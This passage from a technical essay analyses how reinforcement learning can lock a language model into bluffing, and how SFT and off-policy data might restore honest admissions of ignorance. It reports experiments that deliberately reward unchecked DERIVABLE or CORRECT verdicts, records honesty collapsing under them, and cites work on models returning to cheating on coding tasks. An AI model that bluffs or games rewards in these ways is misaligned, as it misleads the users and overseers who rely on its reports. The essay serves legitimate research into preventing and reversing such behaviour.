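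An ordinary sampling setting can also cause strict lock-in. Softmax never gives an answer a probability of exactly zero, but some developers sample with a cutoff that discards the least likely tokens. An admission that needs one of those tokens cannot appear, however large the reward for it. Removing the cutoff makes the admission possible again, though it may still be very unlikely.

### Entropy collapse in language models

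Researchers usually track narrowing in language models by measuring entropy, which is zero when a model puts all its probability on one next token and grows as the probability spreads more evenly. During reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, entropy often falls sharply and stays low, a pattern known as entropy collapse. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters. Its average entropy fell from about 0.37 to 0.12 with one weight update per batch of rollouts, and to 0.018 with four. A model that gave one token a probability of 99.7 per cent at every step, and a second token the rest, would have an entropy of about 0.018.

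The trained model also became overconfident. It gave higher probabilities than before to both its correct and incorrect answers, and the gap between the two narrowed. Entropy also fell on prompts unlike the training problems, though more slowly.

Jin and colleagues trace the collapse mainly to tokens with a positive advantage. When the policy samples such a token, the update raises that token's probability and lowers the others'. Likely tokens are sampled most often, so they get most of this reinforcement. A negative advantage has the opposite effect. When Jin and colleagues discarded all tokens with negative advantages, entropy fell to 0.015, and when they discarded those with positive advantages, it rose to 0.88.

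Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025) add in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* that the effect depends on how likely the token was. Their approximation puts the dividing line at a probability of e^(−H), where H is the entropy at that point in the answer. Rewarding a token above the line lowers entropy, rewarding one below it raises entropy, and penalties do the reverse. Rewarding the reviewer's admission would therefore raise entropy if it begins with a rare token, while penalising a rare unreadable answer would lower it. The approximation treats each logit as independent, and its estimates correlated with the measured changes at only about 0.4, so other influences also matter in a real network.

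A model can learn without its entropy collapsing. Jin and colleagues added an entropy bonus that switches on whenever entropy drops below its starting level. The resulting model had an entropy of 0.31 and solved 45.4 per cent of problems per attempt on average across five mathematics benchmarks, against 45.0 per cent for the collapsed model. But on programming, which was not part of the training, it solved 6.3 per cent of problems per attempt, against 12.4 per cent for the collapsed model.

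Entropy is also a crude guide to whether a particular alternative survives. An admission with a probability of one in a million adds about 0.000014 to the entropy of the choice between admitting and bluffing, so it could disappear without visibly changing the average entropy. A reviewer could also have high entropy because it phrased its bluffs in a thousand ways, yet almost never admit ignorance. Lochab and colleagues likewise point out that a model can remain uncertain from token to token while converging on a few final solutions.

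### Whether long training finds new solutions

A more direct test counts which problems a model can solve at all when it gets many attempts. The standard measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, its pass@k on that problem is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a model solves one problem 30 per cent of the time and another 1 per cent of the time. Training raises the first rate to 90 per cent and cuts the second to 0.01 per cent. Average pass@1 rises from 15.5 to 45 per cent, but average pass@256 falls from 96 to 51 per cent because the model now rarely solves the second problem even in 256 attempts.

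*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports this pattern across several model families, training algorithms and kinds of task. Models trained with reinforcement learning scored higher than the base models they were trained from when k was small, but lower when k was large. The base models could already sample the reasoning that the trained models used. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's outputs, did introduce new reasoning patterns. This contrast is expected if sampling is the bottleneck, because distillation doesn't require the model to find the solution itself.

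Lochab and colleagues attribute the loss at large k to the rich-get-richer effect among correct answers. This can be only part of the explanation, because a model that drops one of two correct methods for a problem still gets that problem right, so its pass@k doesn't fall. The loss must come from other problems, where the remaining method fails and the discarded one would have worked. Their remedy gives this account some support. When they changed GRPO to spread probability more evenly over correct answers, pass@64 on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, rose by up to 10 percentage points. In *Poly-EPO*, Orney, Hamid and colleagues (2026) reward sets of answers for being both correct and varied, and report pass@k gains of up to 20 per cent.

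Proponents of prolonged training argue that ordinary runs stop too early, and that much longer ones find solutions the starting model practically never produced. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' puzzle experiments support this on a small scale, since most runs that had failed to learn the useful switch learned it with four or eight times the budget. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* accepts that standard training tends to stay within the base model's reach, because the problems that most need new reasoning produce no correct rollouts to learn from. It argues that a curriculum can get past this limit, and proposes testing whether problems the base model failed to solve within a large sampling budget become solvable within the same budget after training.

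Jin and colleagues' results are mixed. Across their five mathematics benchmarks, average pass@64 rose from 68.4 per cent before training to 71.3 per cent after GRPO with four updates per batch. On AIME 2025, the number of problems solved within 64 attempts rose from 10 to 17 out of 30. But on MATH500, a set of 500 easier competition problems, pass@64 fell from 95.6 to 90.8 per cent. Average pass@64 on programming and instruction-following also fell, from 55.3 to 52.5 per cent. Sixty-four attempts are too few to distinguish a solution that the base model never produces from one it produces once in 1,000 attempts.

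In October 2026, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* still described the question as unsettled. It reviews evidence that backtracking and checking one's own work, two habits often credited to reinforcement learning, already occur in base models. It also cites an experiment in which Karan and Du, without any training, sampled from a sharpened version of the base model, where each answer's probability is proportional to its original probability raised to a power. With a power of 4, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. Their results on MATH-500 came close to those of GRPO, which suggests that on such problems reinforcement learning mostly makes likely solutions likelier. But this benchmark leaves reinforcement learning little room to do anything else, because Jin and colleagues' untrained model could already solve almost all of it within 64 attempts.

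Large values of k raise a different problem on AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Random guessing would give the right answer at least once in 1,000 attempts about 63 per cent of the time, so a base model's success at large k may partly reflect luck instead of a rare but sound method. Even if these comparisons convincingly favoured prolonged training, they would not show whether it works when it starts as late as it would for the code reviewer. They start from base models with fairly varied outputs, whereas the reviewer's earlier training has already made the admission rare.

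## Does the model keep inside what it no longer shows?

A fair test of lock-in has to start from a model whose good behaviour has already collapsed. Bottman and Oblomkov produced many such models and examined their activations as well as their answers. Their reward favoured bluffing, so narrowed sampling was at most part of the cause of the collapse. Their results still show what remains in the activations after a collapse and when the collapse reverses.

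### A verdict that pays without a check

The main task is a logic puzzle in Datalog, a simple language of facts and rules. Suppose p1 and p2 are facts, p1 and p2 together give p3, and p3 gives p4. Then p4 is derivable. If the last rule requires p6 instead of p3, p4 no longer follows, because nothing gives p6. The real puzzles have 20 statements like p1, and each derivable puzzle has an underivable twin with one statement changed in one rule. The model answers DERIVABLE with a proof, or UNDERIVABLE with a list of everything that does follow, and a program can check either answer.

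Bottman and Oblomkov deliberately rewarded one of these verdicts, DERIVABLE, even without a valid proof. It earned 1 with a valid proof and b = 0.6 with a missing or wrong one. UNDERIVABLE earned r if the model's list passed the check and nothing if it failed. On an underivable puzzle, the model could therefore always earn 0.6 by bluffing with DERIVABLE, while an honest attempt at UNDERIVABLE earned a reward only if the list was right.

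Their code task has the same form. The model receives a Python function that is either correct or contains one small fault. It can answer CORRECT for a guaranteed reward of 0.3, or BUGGY with an input that should expose the fault. BUGGY earns r if the function and the correct version give different results on that input.

If a fraction p of the honest attempts pass the check, an honest attempt earns pr on average. Mixed groups therefore favour honesty on average when pr/b is above 1 and bluffing when it is below 1. The starting model for the puzzles with shorter proofs had p = 0.77, so r had to exceed about 0.78 for honesty to earn more on average.

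The threshold depends on the algorithm. Bottman and Oblomkov didn't divide advantages by the spread of rewards in the group, as standard GRPO does. They calculate that doing so would lower the threshold for the same model to about 0.77, but they didn't train any models that way.

### Runs on either side of the threshold

Bottman and Oblomkov compared two ways of rewarding honest attempts. The checker gives an attempt a reward of r only if it is valid. The lottery gives r at random, with a probability equal to the starting model's success rate. Both give the same average reward at first, but only the checker's average rises as the model improves.

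The table gives results for the shorter proofs. Honesty is the share of unseen underivable puzzles that the model labels UNDERIVABLE when it always picks its most likely next token. The runs at 0.95 lasted 160 steps and the others 100.

| Ratio pr/b | Final honesty with the checker | Final honesty with the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0% (2 seeds) | 0% (1 seed) |
| 0.93 | 35% and 76% (2 seeds) | 0% (1 seed) |
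| 0.95 | 68–85% (4 seeds) | 0–1% (4 seeds) |
| 1.07 | 94% and 96% (2 seeds) | 87% (1 seed) |
| 3.00 | 100% (1 seed) | 100% (1 seed) |

At a ratio of 0.80, honesty fell to 2 per cent or less within 40 steps and never recovered. At 0.95, honesty also fell in all four checker runs, to 6 per cent in one of them, but later recovered. Bottman and Oblomkov tested seven combinations of task and starting model, including a mathematics task where "I don't know" was the guaranteed option. No run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse. For each combination where every run collapsed at some ratio, at most 3 per cent of the final verdicts were honest at the highest such ratio.

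The runs at 0.95 recovered because the success rate of honest attempts rose from 0.77 to about 0.87, which lifted the ratio above 1. A model can also raise its success rate by attempting only the easy puzzles, but that explained just 1 point of a 12-point gain during training.

The lottery runs show that honesty would not have returned without this improvement. In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, all the lottery runs collapsed, while five of the checker runs ended honest, two collapsed and two ended in between. Bottman and Oblomkov describe this as a race in which honest attempts must become good enough before they become too rare.

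The race was slower on puzzles with longer proofs. At a ratio of 0.92, honesty in three checker runs fell to between 4 and 15 per cent by step 40. By then the attempts had improved enough to earn more than bluffs, yet 120 steps later honesty had risen only to between 20 and 47 per cent. According to the escape-time formula, such a recovery would be slower because honest verdicts had become uncommon and, even at the end of training, earned only about 0.1 more than bluffs.

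A model's earlier training also affected the result. Bottman and Oblomkov first trained the longer-proof model for 200 steps with a reward given only for valid proofs and lists, then switched it to the same reward as the three runs above. In three repeats, it stayed at least 67 per cent honest and ended at 78 to 82 per cent. Two models can therefore behave very differently after the same training because one started with better and more settled honest attempts, although longer runs might have closed the gap.

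### How updates spread between items

In the code task, honesty can collapse even when honest attempts receive more reward than bluffs, because rewarding CORRECT on correct programs also makes the model more likely to output CORRECT on buggy ones.

Bottman and Oblomkov derive how large this effect is. Let hᵢ be the probability that the model calls program i buggy. The group for that program pushes the log-odds of BUGGY by an expected amount

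(n − 1) hᵢ(1 − hᵢ) × (average reward for BUGGY − average reward for CORRECT).

That update also moves the log-odds on every other program, in proportion to how closely the two programs' gradients align. After averaging these alignments within and between the two kinds of program, Bottman and Oblomkov find that honesty on buggy programs rises when

p̃r/b > 1 + κ, where κ = s · (W_o c)/(W_t b).

Here W_o and W_t are the sums of h(1 − h) over the correct and buggy programs, respectively, and measure how much the model's verdict still varies on each kind. The average success rate p̃ gives more weight to buggy programs that still get both verdicts from the model. The reward that the model loses by answering BUGGY on a correct program is c, which equals b in the code task.

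The remaining term, s, is the coupling. It is 0 if updates on correct programs don't change the verdict on buggy programs, and 1 if they change it as much as updates on other buggy programs do. For a coding model with 3 billion parameters, s was 0.89 and W_o/W_t was 1.04, so κ was about 0.92. Honest attempts had to receive nearly twice as much reward as bluffs before honesty would rise from the start.

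At a ratio of 1.25, the formula therefore predicts an early fall in honesty. The model's honesty on unseen buggy programs did fall, from 66 per cent to 0 within 30 steps. Meanwhile, the model came to answer CORRECT for nearly all the correct programs, which reduced W_o and so reduced κ. Honesty then rose to 39 per cent by step 100. In a second model, Phi-3.5-mini, honesty fell from 65 per cent to 7 and then rose to 49 over 200 steps.

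When Bottman and Oblomkov removed the correct programs from training, honesty rose to 92 per cent within 10 steps. But by step 30, the model was calling every correct program buggy. Raising the reward for honest attempts to a ratio of 3 had a similar but milder effect. After 100 steps, the two models recognised only about half of the correct programs.

Coupling can also help a rare behaviour return, so the number of useful groups across all related prompts matters more than the number for any one prompt. But every term in the formula contains h(1 − h), so coupling has almost no effect once the model bluffs on nearly all of those prompts.

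Some prompts may also benefit too little from this spreading. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) challenges the assumption that a model can learn any example that sometimes earns a reward. Bottman and Oblomkov cite its finding that the examples models fail to learn have gradients unlike those of other examples. More successful samples might not be enough for a model to learn such prompts.

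### What the activations still contain

Bottman and Oblomkov trained their probe on activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model began its answer. On the starting model for shorter proofs, the probe classified unseen puzzles with 99 per cent accuracy. In ten collapsed models, it still ranked the two kinds of puzzle correctly 92 to 99 per cent of the time (an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99).

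The scores had moved a long way. The probe classifies a puzzle as derivable if its score is above zero. Underivable puzzles averaged between −9 and −18 in the models that ended honest, but between +2 and +13 in the collapsed models, where derivable puzzles averaged between +22 and +27. The two kinds of puzzle were still separate in the collapsed models, but 55 to 98 per cent of the underivable ones were now above the original cutoff, so the probe classified them as derivable, much as the models themselves did.

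Training may have mainly shifted a shared tendency to answer DERIVABLE. If the later layers read roughly the same direction as the probe and apply a fixed cutoff, that shift alone could produce the bluffs. The strong coupling supports this explanation, because early updates moved the verdicts on both kinds of puzzle by almost the same amount. The runs that fell and then recovered also support it, because the original cutoff was again right for more than 90 per cent of puzzles. But a probe only reads activations, so it can't show that the shift caused the bluffing. Testing that requires changing the activations, which a later section discusses.

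The result may also not hold for the code reviewer. The Datalog reward continued to favor working out what followed from the rules, since DERIVABLE earned 1 with a valid proof and only 0.6 without one. In the code task, CORRECT earned 0.3 however carefully the model had read the program. Training might therefore more easily erode the model's internal distinction between correct and buggy programs, and the published probe results cover only Datalog. Even the Datalog models had at most 200 steps of reinforcement learning that rewarded bluffing, much less than a large commercial model would receive.

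### The missing test

These collapses don't show that narrowed sampling can hold a behaviour in place by itself. At a ratio of 0.80, honest attempts on the shorter proofs would have to succeed about 97 per cent of the time to earn as much reward as bluffs. The same starting model reached only 87 per cent even after 100 steps of training with a reward that strongly favoured honesty, so the reward would still have taught the collapsed models to bluff if they had sampled honest attempts constantly.

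A similar question arises in *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), which studies models that stop cheating on coding tasks for a while and then return to it. On easier tasks, one of two models kept solving problems honestly. Another experiment limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update, and cheating returned sooner when the limit was lowered from 50 to 10. *From Rebound to Remedy* concludes that cheating returns when honest solving brings too little reward compared with cheating. But lowering the limit didn't change the reward for each correct solution. It reduced the number of correct solutions that training could learn from, as a shortage of samples would, so the result fits both explanations.

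A clean test would be to change a collapsed model's reward so that honest attempts earn more than bluffs, then continue on-policy training on the same kind of prompt, with no outside examples. If honesty stayed near zero for the whole training budget, narrowed sampling would be a plausible explanation. Bottman and Oblomkov's appendices list every Datalog and code run, and none of those runs does this.

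Their code runs at a ratio of 1.25 come closest. Honest attempts earned more than bluffs on average throughout, yet honesty nearly disappeared because of the coupling, then began to return through on-policy training alone. This is evidence against lock-in, but only for a brief and perhaps shallow collapse. The first model gave almost no honest verdicts for about 40 steps, but honesty was measured only on its most likely answers. Even if it had sampled BUGGY 10 per cent of the time on every program, its measured honesty would have been zero.

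Another run trained a model for 100 steps with a generous lottery and then switched it to the checker at a lower reward. Its honesty fell to 29 per cent, then recovered to 83. Because the model started out almost entirely honest, this run shows how a model can resist a collapse but provides little evidence about escaping a complete one.

In the three published runs where the 3-billion-parameter coding model collapsed, the final samples on unseen buggy programs contained only 3 to 5 honest attempts. That is about 0.3 per cent of the samples, with four taken on each of 337 programs. Each training step had eight rollouts for each of about 32 buggy programs, so a restarted run would begin with about 0.8 mixed groups per step, or roughly 150 in 200 steps if the rate stayed the same. That seems enough for training to make progress, so a shortage of samples would be a poor explanation if the restart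 failed.

Some of the Datalog models would be a harder test, because honest attempts had almost vanished from their training samples. In either case, the experimenter should first measure how often the collapsed model's remaining attempts succeed. A reward that favoured honesty at the original success rate may no longer favour it if that rate has changed.

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues tested the other half of the argument, since the rare action in their puzzles did earn more. They could use the model from before reinforcement learning to estimate how many useful groups a run would contain. The learning rate, optimizer and model size affected how many such groups the run needed. But their models had not learned the better action and then lost it through reinforcement learning, as the code reviewer may have done.

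A collapsed policy can stay collapsed under conditions that would have kept a varied policy from collapsing. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) studies a toy policy with 64 actions arranged in a ring, where an action earns more when other samples agree with it. After every update, a little probability leaks from each action to its neighbours. With plain policy gradient and sampled rewards, reversing a collapse took 1.4 times as much leakage as preventing one. With Adam, the two amounts were almost identical. The reward in this model encourages collapse, so the figures don't apply directly to a corrected reward, but the difference between optimizers is a reason to run the clean test with the one developers use.

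### Loss of plasticity in earlier work

A restarted model could also fail because its weights had become hard to train. Researchers first studied this loss of plasticity mainly in much smaller networks, including some that learned games or robot control from scratch. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reviews this history and describes several ways plasticity can be lost.

A network can lose plasticity as it accumulates dead units. Many networks use units that output zero whenever their input is negative. If such a unit outputs zero for every example, no gradient passes through it, so training can't revive it directly. *Plasticine* (2025), a software library for studying plasticity, therefore tracks the fraction of active units.

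Another is a fall in feature rank, the number of independent directions the activations use. *Plasticine* takes the singular values of the activations, which give the amount of variation in each direction, and counts how many of the largest are needed to reach 99 per cent of their total. If a layer with 500 units used only five directions, later layers would have little information for telling situations apart.

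In 2022 Nikishin and colleagues described primacy bias, a lasting influence of early experience, in agents that store past experience and train on it repeatedly. The earliest experience is in storage the longest, so the agent trains on it most often and can overfit to it. In 2024 Dohare and colleagues found that standard networks could lose all their plasticity within a few million updates when learning one task after another. To remedy this, they kept replacing the least useful units during training.

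Moalla and colleagues (2024), in *No Representation, No Trust*, found a more severe failure in agents trained with PPO, which, like GRPO, learns from its own samples. In the Atari game Phoenix, an agent's internal representation became so poor that the agent could barely act differently in different situations. PPO's limit on how far each update can change the policy also broke down, and the agent could not recover. More samples of the better action would not have solved this, because the network could hardly distinguish the situations that called for it. In Bottman and Oblomkov's collapsed models, by contrast, a probe could still separate the two kinds of puzzle almost perfectly.

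These older results may not carry over directly to language models. Nikishin and colleagues attributed primacy bias to replaying a growing store of old experience, which on-policy training doesn't do. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, found that networks keep their plasticity longer when tasks change gradually than when they change abruptly. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found the greatest loss very early in training on simulated robots, but it measured this in the critic, a separate network that predicts future reward, and GRPO has no critic.

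Plasticity loss is also hard to measure. *AltNet* (2025) notes that its precise cause is unknown and uses performance as a proxy, but narrowed sampling can also keep performance low.

### Measurements on language models

*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed recent measurements. They checked how far reinforcement learning moves a language model by predicting the trained model's outputs from the starting model's gradients. The prediction is accurate only if training hasn't changed the network's internal workings much. They measured the prediction error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical.

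The divergence was between 0.04 and 0.13 for four models trained with reinforcement learning, compared with 12.7 and 17.9 for two trained with SFT. The main directions in the activations also rotated much less under reinforcement learning. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly relies on features the starting model already has, which would explain why it is slow to learn hard problems.

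These findings don't show that the weights have become hard to train. One of the SFT models and one of the reinforcement-learning models started from the same 8-billion-parameter model, and their divergences were 17.9 and 0.04 respectively. The starting weights could evidently change a great deal under some training, although the two runs used different data. Reinforcement learning may have changed the model less because its updates were weaker. Small changes to the activations also make it more likely that the distinction the code reviewer needs is still there.

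In a smaller experiment, Nguyen and colleagues trained an image classifier on handwritten digits, with some digits much rarer than others, and then applied GRPO. The network took longer to learn the digits that had been rarer. They attribute the delay to poor features for the rare digits, and found that the network's gradients did match those labels less well. But a classifier that has rarely seen a digit will also rarely guess it, so the escape-time formula predicts a delay too. Supervised training on the rare digits from the same starting point would help separate these causes.

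Their longest language-model run is better evidence on trainability. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on hard mathematics problems for 2,048 steps. Its pass@128 rose steadily on test problems that the starting model had failed to solve, while its performance on easier problems declined. Luck could explain some of the newly solved problems, but not a gain that keeps growing during training, so the model was still learning new skills even as it lost old ones.

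*Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes another way long training can stall. Extending one run caused a sudden drop in its scores on programming problems, and in other cases progress stopped. Training became effective again after the developers reset the optimizer's running record of past gradients and the reference policy, an earlier copy of the model that training penalises the current model for moving away from. Neither reset changes the model's weights, so the weights could still learn, though the stalled scores alone might have suggested otherwise.

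There is some evidence of dormant units in language models, but not from on-policy reinforcement learning. *Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay* (2025) counts a unit as dormant if its activity varies far less between tokens than is typical for its layer. In two 3-billion-parameter models, the share of dormant units kept rising under direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. Periodic resets limited the rise.

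SFT can do more damage than the reinforcement learning that follows it. When Liu and colleagues trained a model on the same supervised data 32 times, a small subset of its weights moved very far from their original values. Later reinforcement learning changed the weights much less and did not undo this shift. A code reviewer that learned from heavy SFT to bluff may therefore be harder to retrain than one that learned to do so during reinforcement learning.

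Pre-training also reduces plasticity. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found signs of this even when they trained on a constant mixture of languages, and they expect it to affect ordinary language models eventually. But *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026) found that larger models were less sensitive to what they had learned first, and that their later learning overlapped less with the units most involved in early learning. Most of these experiments used small models, so their results may overstate the problem for large ones.

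A more direct measurement would be to train checkpoints from throughout a long reinforcement-learning run on written admissions, as in the earlier test. Nguyen and colleagues measured how far models moved and which problems they learned to solve, but did not run this test.

### If plasticity does fall

Narrowed sampling would then no longer fully explain a persistent habit. The code reviewer would learn less from each admission it happened to sample, and written examples would also take longer to work.

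The two problems would also make each other worse. The escape-time formula assumes a constant step size. If a loss of plasticity halved the effective step size, escape would take twice as long, and if the step size kept shrinking, escape might never happen. Suppose the step size starts at 0.1 and halves every 1,000 updates, with a reward gap of 1. The step sizes would add up to only about 144, however long the run. In the two-behaviour model, an admission with a starting probability below about 0.35 per cent would then never become common, even with exact gradients. Lowering the learning rate too quickly could have the same effect, but a developer could fix that by raising it again.

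Repairing plasticity could also change the policy's outputs, which makes the cause harder to identify. Liu and colleagues averaged an overtrained model's weights with those of its base model, which restored much of the lost benefit of reinforcement learning and most of the variety in the model's outputs. They also reset the units that contributed most to its overconfident answers. If a code reviewer began to admit ignorance after such a repair, its weights might have become easier to train, or it might only have begun to sample admissions again. Training the repaired and unrepaired versions on written admissions would help separate these explanations.

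## Can supervised examples or off-policy data restore the missing behaviour?

So far, written admissions have served to test whether the code reviewer can still learn. They are also the most direct way to bring the admission back, because the trainers supply the behaviour and the model doesn't have to sample it. Other uses of outside data are less reliable, because a reinforcement-learning algorithm can learn almost nothing from a perfect admission, depending on how it weights the example.

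### Why supervised examples work quickly

In the two-behaviour model, each written admission pushes the admission's logit up by 1 − p, while policy gradient pushes it up by only p(1 − p)Δ on average. With a step size of 0.1, raising p from one in a million to one in ten takes about 60 supervised updates, compared with about 5 million policy-gradient updates.

The two methods are still closely related. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) prove that, in their path-finding setting, policy gradient with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise has the same loss as SFT on the correct answers the model has just sampled. The factor p comes from how rarely the model samples those answers. *GFT* (2026) starts from SFT instead and rewrites it as on-policy policy gradient with a reward of 1 for reproducing the example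 exactly and a weight of 1/π(y | x), which cancels the effect of how rarely the model would sample the example.

The advantage is just as large when an admission needs several unlikely steps. Suppose it needs three, each with a probability of 1 per cent. A written example contains all three, so SFT pushes up the logit of each step by 0.99 at once. Policy gradient has nothing to reinforce until the model happens to take all three in the same answer.

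Supervised examples don't have to restore the missing behaviour fully, because reinforcement learning can do the rest. Once the behaviour's probability p reaches 0.1, 57 per cent of groups of eight samples contain both behaviours, and policy gradient needs only about 66 more updates to make the two equally likely. Stopping SFT at p = 0.001 instead would take about 24 fewer supervised updates but leave about 5,000 updates for reinforcement learning.

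Some recent variants of SFT restore the factor p. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) treats SFT as a flawed policy gradient and proposes a correction called DFT. According to the formula in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), DFT multiplies the loss on each token by the model's current probability for that token. The push on the token's logit becomes p(1 − p), as in policy gradient with a reward gap of 1. DFT would again need about 5 million updates if the admission depends on a single token with a probability of one in a million, but only about 500 if it depends on three tokens at 1 per cent each, because DFT weights each token separately.

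*Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) also starts from the link with policy gradient but reaches nearly the opposite weighting. It points out that SFT has no baseline, so SFT treats every example as equally valuable however well the model already does. To correct this, it subtracts the model's current success probability from each example's weight. If the model has a one-in-a-million chance of producing an admission, an example of that admission keeps almost its full weight at first, and the weight falls as the model learns. For the code reviewer, this is much the safer of the two corrections.

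### Why off-policy reinforcement learning can stay slow

Suppose the trainers keep the reward and the reinforcement-learning algorithm but take the answers from another source, such as a person or an older checkpoint. Let μ(y) be the probability that the source produces answer y. Standard off-policy training corrects for the change of source by multiplying each answer's update by the importance weight π(y)/μ(y). The expected update is then

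Σ μ(y) · [π(y)/μ(y)] · r(y) ∇ log π(y) = Σ π(y) · r(y) ∇ log π(y).

The source's probability cancels, leaving the on-policy gradient with its factor p. If the source admits ignorance half the time, each admission gets a weight of p/0.5, or 2p. Half the samples are admissions, and each contributes 2p(1 − p)Δ, so the expected gradient is still p(1 − p)Δ.

Outside data solves the problem of missing samples. At p = 10⁻⁶, on-policy training gets one large update in a million rollouts, while the weighted data gives a tiny update from every second sample. The weighted gradient estimate is far less noisy, but its average is no larger, so prompts with ordinary gradients would still outweigh it in a shared batch.

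The same arithmetic applies to replay, in which training reuses the model's own past outputs. *R3* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) stores every answer with its reward. When all the answers in a new group fail, it adds earlier successes on the same prompt to the group, so that the advantages are no longer zero. This requires at least one earlier success. If a code reviewer used to admit ignorance, its training logs might contain many such answers, or the trainers could sample some from a checkpoint saved before the habit formed. But if the older model admitted ignorance 10 per cent of the time and the current one does so once in a million answers, an exact importance weight would multiply the update from each of those answers by 0.00001.

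The algorithm therefore has to drop or reshape the importance-sampling weight to escape the bottleneck. Either way, training no longer follows the gradient of the current policy's average reward. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes one such method, *Group Variance Policy Optimization*, which trains on another policy's outputs without importance sampling.

### Mixing demonstrations into the group

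LUFFY, the method introduced in *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025), adds demonstrations directly to GRPO. Each group contains seven answers from the model being trained and one from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. If all seven of the model's answers fail, the demonstration gets the same large advantage as a lone admission in an ordinary group of eight. If the model starts solving the problem itself, the demonstration's advantage shrinks and more of the training signal comes from the model's own correct answers.

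A reward difference in every group isn't enough if the demonstration still carries an importance weight. Yan and colleagues set the source's probability to 1, partly because the two models divide text into tokens differently. The weight on each demonstrated token then equals p, the current model's probability for that token, so the push is again proportional to p(1 − p). In their experiments, training quickly reinforced the demonstrated tokens that were already likely but neglected the unlikely ones, and the model's entropy collapsed faster than under ordinary on-policy training. The model's early lead over on-policy training later disappeared.

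LUFFY therefore replaces the weight p with p/(p + γ), where γ is 0.1. Differentiating this gives a push on the token's logit of

γp(1 − p) / (p + γ)²

for an advantage of 1. The table compares it with the alternatives.

| Probability of the demonstrated token | Weight equal to p | LUFFY's reshaped weight | SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.00001 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.99 |
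| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.50 |

The reshaping helps most with tokens that are uncommon but not extremely rare. When p is far below γ, the push is about p/γ, so with γ at 0.1 it is ten times as large as without reshaping but still proportional to p. A token with a probability of one in a million would still need about half a million updates, down from 5 million. Lowering γ to 0.01 would increase the gain to a hundredfold. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026), which reproduced LUFFY as a baseline, tried 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2 and chose 0.1, but it was training on mathematics problems, not trying to restore a behaviour that training had suppressed.

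LUFFY's clearest success was with Llama-3.1-8B. On-policy reinforcement learning worked on an easy set of mathematics problems, but on a hard set its training reward collapsed to zero because the model hardly ever produced a correct solution. LUFFY's reward rose steadily on both sets, which is good evidence that demonstrations can let training progress even when the model rarely succeeds on its own. However, the solutions were long, and a model can fail at a long solution because it contains many moderately unlikely steps. LUFFY's weighting is well suited to that kind of failure. The code reviewer's admission might instead depend on one extremely unlikely step at the start.

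Yan and colleagues also compared several ways of using the demonstrations with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The figures are average scores in per cent.

| Training | Six mathematics benchmarks | Three benchmarks outside mathematics training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0 | 15.4 |
| On-policy reinforcement learning | 45.5 | 57.3 |
| SFT | 44.1 | 47.5 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 48.2 | 44.8 |
| LUFFY | 50.1 | 57.8 |

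SFT followed by reinforcement learning beat on-policy training on mathematics but did much worse elsewhere, despite using about twice as many demonstrations as LUFFY. Yan and colleagues blame rigid imitation, such as copying DeepSeek-R1's very long answers. SFT strongly raises the probability of every unlikely token in an example, whether the token is part of an important step or only reflects the writer's style. The factor p that makes a rare behaviour slow to learn also limits this copying. A developer who wants the admission back quickly has to give up some of that protection, which is a reason to use few examples and write them in the model's own style.

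### Learning the value of each answer

Q-learning avoids the factor p in another way. It estimates how much reward each action will bring and chooses the actions with the highest estimates. For a single choice, it moves an action's estimate Q towards the reward r by reducing (Q − r)². The size of that update depends on how wrong the estimate is, not on how likely the model was to choose the action. Researchers have used Q-learning widely for games but rarely for language models.

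Suppose the model's logits serve as its estimates of reward, as in Wang and colleagues' analysis. If the admission has probability p = 10⁻⁶, its logit could start at −6.9 and the bluff's at 6.9. If the admission earns 1 and the bluff 0, each update with a step size of 0.1 closes a fifth of the remaining gap between a behaviour's logit and its reward. After 13 examples of each behaviour, from any source, the admission has the higher logit.

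Wang and colleagues used Q-learning to train small transformers to find a path between two points in a network. Training on the starting model's outputs gave similar accuracy to training on the current model's outputs. The models trained with Q-learning also kept producing several correct routes. Policy gradient reached 100 per cent accuracy on its training problems but ended up producing only one route for each pair of points.

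These benefits depended on the reward. When the model was rewarded only for a complete valid path, Q-learning collapsed to nearly zero accuracy. Q-learning worked when the reward also penalised each step between two unconnected points. In theory, rewarding only the outcome drives the estimates for nearly all intermediate steps to the same value, so they don't distinguish good steps from bad ones. A code reviewer builds its answer from many tokens, and it's not obvious how a grader should score each one.

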